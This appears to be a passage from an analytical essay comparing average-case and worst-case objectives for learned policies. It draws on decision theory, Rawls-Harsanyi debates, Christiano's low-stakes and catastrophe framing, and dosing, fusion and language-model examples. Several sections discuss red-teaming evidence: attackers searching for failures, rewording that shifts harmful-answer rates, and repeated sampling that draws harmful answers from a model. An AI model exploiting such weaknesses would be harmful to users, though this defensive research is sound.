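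Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the highest probability of a rare behaviour across a much larger set of prompts. They estimate the probability for each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest. Suppose the top 1 per cent of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the share of prompts falls tenfold, the top 0.01 per cent have a probability of at least about 0.002, and the top 0.001 per cent at least about 0.017. A test of only 1,000 prompts can therefore give a forecast of about 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

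In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 34 per cent of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method also requires risk to rise gradually from prompt to prompt. If a test of policy B misses the rare context, the results contain no trend from which to forecast the risk.

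Measuring such small probabilities used to take very many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by a factor of 10 to 20, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also show that testing one answer per prompt can miss many harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B produced only its most likely answer, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When it produced 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

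Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A forecast based on last month's prompts can therefore be badly wrong if users start phrasing the same requests differently.

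## When is each criterion the right target?

Average loss is the natural target when we know which contexts the policy will encounter and can tolerate any single mistake. There is more reason to target worst-case loss if someone will search for the policy's failures, if one mistake can do permanent damage, or if each context is a person with a claim to good treatment. The choice also depends on how much feedback is available, because limiting the loss in every context can take far more feedback than limiting the average.

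### Decision rules with and without probabilities

Decision theory has several rules for choosing when we have no probabilities for the circumstances. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists Laplace's principle of treating all circumstances as equally likely, Wald's maximin, Savage's minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion. Under maximin, which Abraham Wald developed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), we choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed minimizing the largest regret instead, where regret is the difference between the outcome and the best one available in the same circumstances. If the unknown circumstance is the context, regret is the gap, so minimizing W follows Savage's rule rather than Wald's.

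*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues against maximin with a choice between two jobs. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash. Maximin therefore requires staying, however small the risk of a crash and however good the Chicago job.

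Minimax regret can give the same answer. Let the poor job be worth 0, the excellent job 1 and death −100. Staying has a regret of 1 if the plane would have landed safely, and flying has a regret of 100 if it crashes, so staying minimises the maximum regret. But if the probability of a crash is one in a million, the expected regret is only 0.0001 for flying and about 1 for staying.

Harsanyi concludes that following maximin amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. This is true of maximin, because it favours staying however good the Chicago job is, and no smaller probability would justify that. Minimax regret implies a probability of one half in this example, because it favours staying as long as the Chicago job is worth less than 100, as would someone who maximized expected utility and thought a crash as likely as a safe landing. One half is still absurdly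 high for a commercial flight, so Harsanyi's objection also applies to W when we have good evidence about p.

Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both makes no sense, and choosing one shows whether the person thinks the candidate's chance of winning is at least or at most even. More generally, anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. Harsanyi cites a 1954 book for this theory by Savage, who had proposed minimax regret three years earlier.

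We can use expected suboptimality even when we are unsure about p, although a common objection to it is that p is often a guess. Suppose we think it equally likely that the rare context, where policy B loses 0.5, has a probability of 0.01 or 0.10. Expected suboptimality is linear in p, so averaging over the two possibilities is the same as using a probability of 0.055. B's average gap is then 0.0275, which is worse than policy A's constant 0.02, so accounting for our uncertainty favours the more cautious policy A without any appeal to the worst case.

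The answer depends on the weight we give each possibility. If the weight on 0.10 is below one third, B is better. Two people with the same records may disagree about that weight, but a small W limits the average loss for every p, so they don't have to settle the disagreement. Harsanyi himself accepts maximin as an approximation in studies of income tax, where it reduces the need for detailed comparisons between people.

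### Who or what picks the contexts

Relying on the average carries little risk when contexts come from a stable source with good records. Over a million independent uses, policy B would lose about 5,000 units in total, and the actual total would rarely differ from this by more than 150 units. An operator who cares about the total would lose about 15,000 more units by choosing policy A for its smaller W.

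A learner that targets W may also use labels on contexts that never occur. A context with probability one in a billion has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in a million uses, yet it counts as much towards W as any other.

W is attractive mainly because it requires no p, but it does require a set of contexts X. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and nearly all are gibberish. If every answer to a gibberish prompt is equally useless, the gap for that prompt is zero and W does not rise. But the learner starts without this information, and if its confidence widths are largest for gibberish prompts, it would send those prompts to the labellers.

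Somebody therefore has to decide which contexts to include. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) counts a failure only if the system's observations were plausible, so that we have a right to expect the system to handle them. Sorting contexts into plausible and implausible is a crude judgement about their probabilities. It requires much less knowledge than a full estimate of p, but people can still get it wrong or disagree about it.

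Attackers choose their contexts after studying the policy, so no fixed p describes them. Suppose a share ε of uses comes from attackers who always find the worst context, and the rest come from p. The average loss is then

(1 − ε) · E_p(π) + ε · W(π)

For policy B this is 0.005 + 0.495ε, which reaches policy A's 0.02 when ε is about 3 per cent. If attackers are rarer than that and the loss from each attack is no larger than the gap, B is the better policy. But a weakness can make ε grow, because once one attacker publishes a prompt that works, others can copy it. W should therefore get more weight than the current ε would give it.

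Good average performance is weak evidence that a policy can withstand attackers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) notes that systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain, such as AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance.

### Low stakes and high stakes

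In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He argues that good average performance is enough in this case, even if the contexts change. The system may do badly for a while after a change, but its mistakes matter little while it learns from the new contexts.

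Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from its data. The goal is a total loss of order ρk√T over T decisions, compared with a system that pursues the right objective. Christiano measures the loss from each decision by assuming that the system will make every later decision well, so the total loss is the sum of these individual losses. Gradient descent keeps such a sum to order √T if the loss function is convex. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, and he gives only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them.

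Dividing by T gives an average loss of order ρk/√T. Ignoring constants, this falls below 1 per cent of ρ only when T exceeds 10,000 · k². With a delay of k = 1,000 decisions, T must exceed ten billion. A large website may make that many recommendations, but a hospital will not treat that many patients.

Christiano's argument also relies on continued learning. A policy that stays fixed after the learning phase can't adapt when p changes, so low stakes alone don't justify judging it by its average suboptimality under the old p. The operator must also have reason to expect p to stay stable, or be ready to retrain. Christiano adds that many small decisions can together do great harm if people can't understand what the system is doing. If the reward function doesn't penalize that harm, neither W nor E_p measures it.

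The average loss per decision can be badly misleading when one failure destroys the benefits of later decisions. Suppose a system provides one unit of benefit per use, and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that permanently ends the service. If we count a failure as the loss of one unit, the average loss is 0.0001 per use. But the service will last about 10,000 uses on average, so an operator who planned a million uses loses, on average, about 99 per cent of the planned benefit.

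Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event that we are unwilling to let happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He judges a learner by its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a million uses below 1 per cent requires a probability per use of about 1 in 100 million or less. A small W does not ensure this if the policy acts at random, because the gap measures only expected loss.

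The framework assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that if we judge only by outcomes, some environments produce a catastrophe no matter how the system acts. Measuring gaps avoids this problem, because a car has a gap of zero if no action could have prevented the collision.

In principle, a learner could search every possible environment for catastrophic behaviour, add each failure to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. This takes exponential time, so Christiano suggests training an adversary to find failures instead. The system is then safe only if no failure the adversary missed occurs in the real world. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training with a language model in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They found that, on their chosen task,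 conservative thresholds gave high worst-case reliability with minimal effect on average performance. This result is a counterexample to the idea that caution must greatly reduce average performance, though it may not hold for other tasks.

Christiano's standard for a satisfactory system, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts, combines behaviour that is always acceptable with a high average reward. If we can express acceptable behaviour as a largest tolerable gap τ, the target becomes

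minimize E_p(π) subject to g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X

If the target is to minimize expected suboptimality while keeping the gap in every context tolerable, the learner stops working on a context once its gap is tolerable and uses the remaining budget to improve the average. A learner that minimizes worst-case suboptimality, W, would keep working on the largest gap even if that gap were already tolerable.

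### Contexts that are people

The philosopher John Rawls judged the basic institutions of a society by how well its worst-off members do. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) stresses that this criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things." His reasons for the fairness criterion do not depend on the rule for uncertainty, so they would still apply if p were known exactly. Even if a hospital knows that exactly 1 per cent of its patients are in the rare context, those patients could object that policy B sacrifices them to save everyone else a loss of 0.02.

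Harsanyi defends the average with a different idea of fairness. He argues that to judge impartially, we should choose as if we had an equal chance of being any member of society, and that a rational person in that position would choose the highest average utility. A patient who was equally likely to be anyone in the population would choose B, because its expected loss is 0.005 instead of 0.02.

He also argues that giving priority to the worst-off can waste scarce treatment. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain several months of life from it. Under Rawls's criterion, the drug goes to the cancer patient. Harsanyi considers this clearly wrong because the drug would do the otherwise healthy patient much more good. Minimizing W leads to the same choice as Harsanyi's, since that patient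 would lose more without the drug.

But W also has another fault that Harsanyi finds in Rawls's criterion. It gives one person's interests absolute priority over those of any number of other people. Suppose one policy causes a loss of 0.5 for one person, and another causes a loss of 0.4 for each of 1,000 people. The second policy has the smaller W, although its total loss is 400, compared with 0.5 for the first.

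In reply to Harsanyi's examples, Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered that scale makes no moral difference, since a country allocating medical resources faces the same choice as a doctor, but for hundreds of thousands of people. Neither position supports minimizing W for a dosing rule. A limit on each person's loss is easier to defend, provided meeting it does not increase other people's losses too much. For every 10,000 patients, replacing policy B with policy A reduces the loss of 100 people by 0.48 each and increases the loss of the other 9,900 by 0.02 each, and whether that is fair cannot be determined from the data.

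### What the learner can afford

If contexts arrive at random and share no structure, most sampling budgets are too small to achieve a low worst-case suboptimality W, because the rare contexts appear too few times. A practical alternative is to let the policy act only in contexts where it has enough data and refer the other cases to a specialist.

A learner that can choose its contexts may have to pay more for some of them. Shahverdikondori and colleagues mention that a study may recruit different groups at different costs. Suppose each patient from group j costs c_j, the groups share no structure, and gaps shrink with the square root of the number of patients. For a fixed total cost, the average gap is smallest when the number of patients from each group is proportional to

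(p_j / c_j)^(2/3)

Suppose two groups are equally common, but patients in one cost eight times as much to recruit. The learner minimizes expected suboptimality by recruiting a quarter as many patients from the expensive group as from the other. To minimize the worst-case suboptimality W, it should recruit equal numbers from both groups whatever the cost.

A worst-case target can become practical when contexts share structure. With 1,000 separate contexts and ten actions in each, limiting every gap to 0.1 takes on the order of a million questions. If a linear reward model with ten parameters covers all the contexts, about 10,000 questions are enough, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This reduction requires the model to hold in rare contexts too, where the learner has the least data to check it. Expected suboptimality is less sensitive to errors in rare contexts because they contribute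 little to the average.

### Writing severity into the reward

Another proposal is to keep the average but make the reward reflect how much harm each mistake does. This fits Harsanyi's view that a person's utilities should express how important each outcome is to them. Char and colleagues allow an importance weight for each context, which serves a similar purpose.

Weighting errors by severity can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the warfarin experiment of Brunskill and colleagues, every wrong dose has a reward of 0. Suppose one rule gives 30 per cent of patients a dose that is one level off, while another is one level off for 20 per cent and two levels off for 5 per cent. The second rule gets fewer doses wrong. But if a two-level error does four times as much harm as a one-level error, the second rule's average harm is 0.20 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the first.

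A weight on the context cannot distinguish mild mistakes from severe ones, because it multiplies both equally. The reward for each action has to include the severity of the mistake. This works well when losses are additive and we know roughly how bad each outcome is and how often it will occur.

Preference feedback makes it hard to learn how bad an answer is. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, an answer that is worse by 10 units wins about one comparison in 22,000, and an answer that is worse by 20 wins about one in 485 million. Labellers will reject both answers almost every time, so ordinary comparisons can't show which is far more harmful, and someone has to set the penalty separately.

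A large penalty has no effect on training if the failure is so rare that it never appears in the data. With a penalty of a million units, an error of one in a million in the failure's estimated probability causes an error of one unit in the estimated average loss. The designer therefore needs to search for severe failures deliberately, even if the average is the final criterion.

With a penalty of a million units for a catastrophe, a policy may accept a one-in-a-billion chance of one in return for any gain above 0.001 per use. Some people will object that no gain can justify any risk of catastrophe. Harsanyi would reply that people accept such risks whenever they cross a street or drive over a bridge. I find this convincing when we can estimate the risk well, but when we can't, a strict limit on dangerous behaviour is safer than an average that looks precise but depends on an unreliable probability.

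### Four applications

In a dosing trial, clinicians usually know much about the patient population, and nobody is choosing patients to make the dosing rule fail. Both facts favour the average as the criterion. But a wrong dose can cause serious harm, and each patient has a claim to good treatment. A sensible target is the average harm, with a limit on the loss in each medically important group, such as carriers of a particular genetic marker. Recruiting extra patients from rare groups helps the trial meet that limit.

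For recommendations of jokes or films, expected suboptimality is usually enough. A bad suggestion does little harm, and the operator can see from the site's logs who visits and can retrain as tastes change. Brunskill and colleagues also give the example of marketers who seek out customers from underrepresented segments. They can do this purely to improve the average, because those customers may be especially informative.

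Fusion control is less clear-cut. Char and colleagues use a reward that already combines plasma stability with the efficiency of the fusion reaction. But in a real tokamak, each action affects the next state, so the distribution of states depends on the policy. An average over a fixed distribution p could give too little weight to a state that the controller makes common. The researchers acknowledge that the real goal is a good sequence of actions.

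With seven plasma states and 200 simulations, the learner can run about 28 simulations per state, so checking every state is realistic even though each simulation takes more than an hour. A controller for the full range of states would need a limit on losses in the unstable states it might reach, as well as a good average. The simulator also has to be accurate in those states, because a worst-case learner could otherwise use up its simulations on states where the simulator is wrong.

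Language models have both ordinary users and attackers. Mehta and colleagues note that expert feedback can be especially costly in areas such as safety and health, so it makes sense to divide the labelling budget. One part can improve the average quality of answers to ordinary users' prompts. The other can fund a search for failures on a stated set of dangerous requests, with a strict limit on the probability of an unacceptable answer. Choosing prompts by uncertainty alone does not divide the budget this way, because the model may be most uncertain about which of two harmless poems is better.

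The table matches each condition to a suitable target. Where several conditions apply, the policy may need to meet more than one.

| Condition | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| p is known and stable, and losses are small and add up | Expected suboptimality |
| p is uncertain, but we can weight the alternatives | Expected suboptimality under the weighted average of the distributions |
| p may shift by a limited amount | A criterion between the average and the worst case |
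| Attackers search for failures, but each success has a limited cost | The average, plus extra weight on W |
| One failure can be irreversible | A strict limit on its probability, then the average |
| Each context is a person with a claim to good treatment | The average, with a limit on each person's or group's loss |
| Contexts share no structure and outnumber the questions | The average, or the worst case over a smaller stated set |
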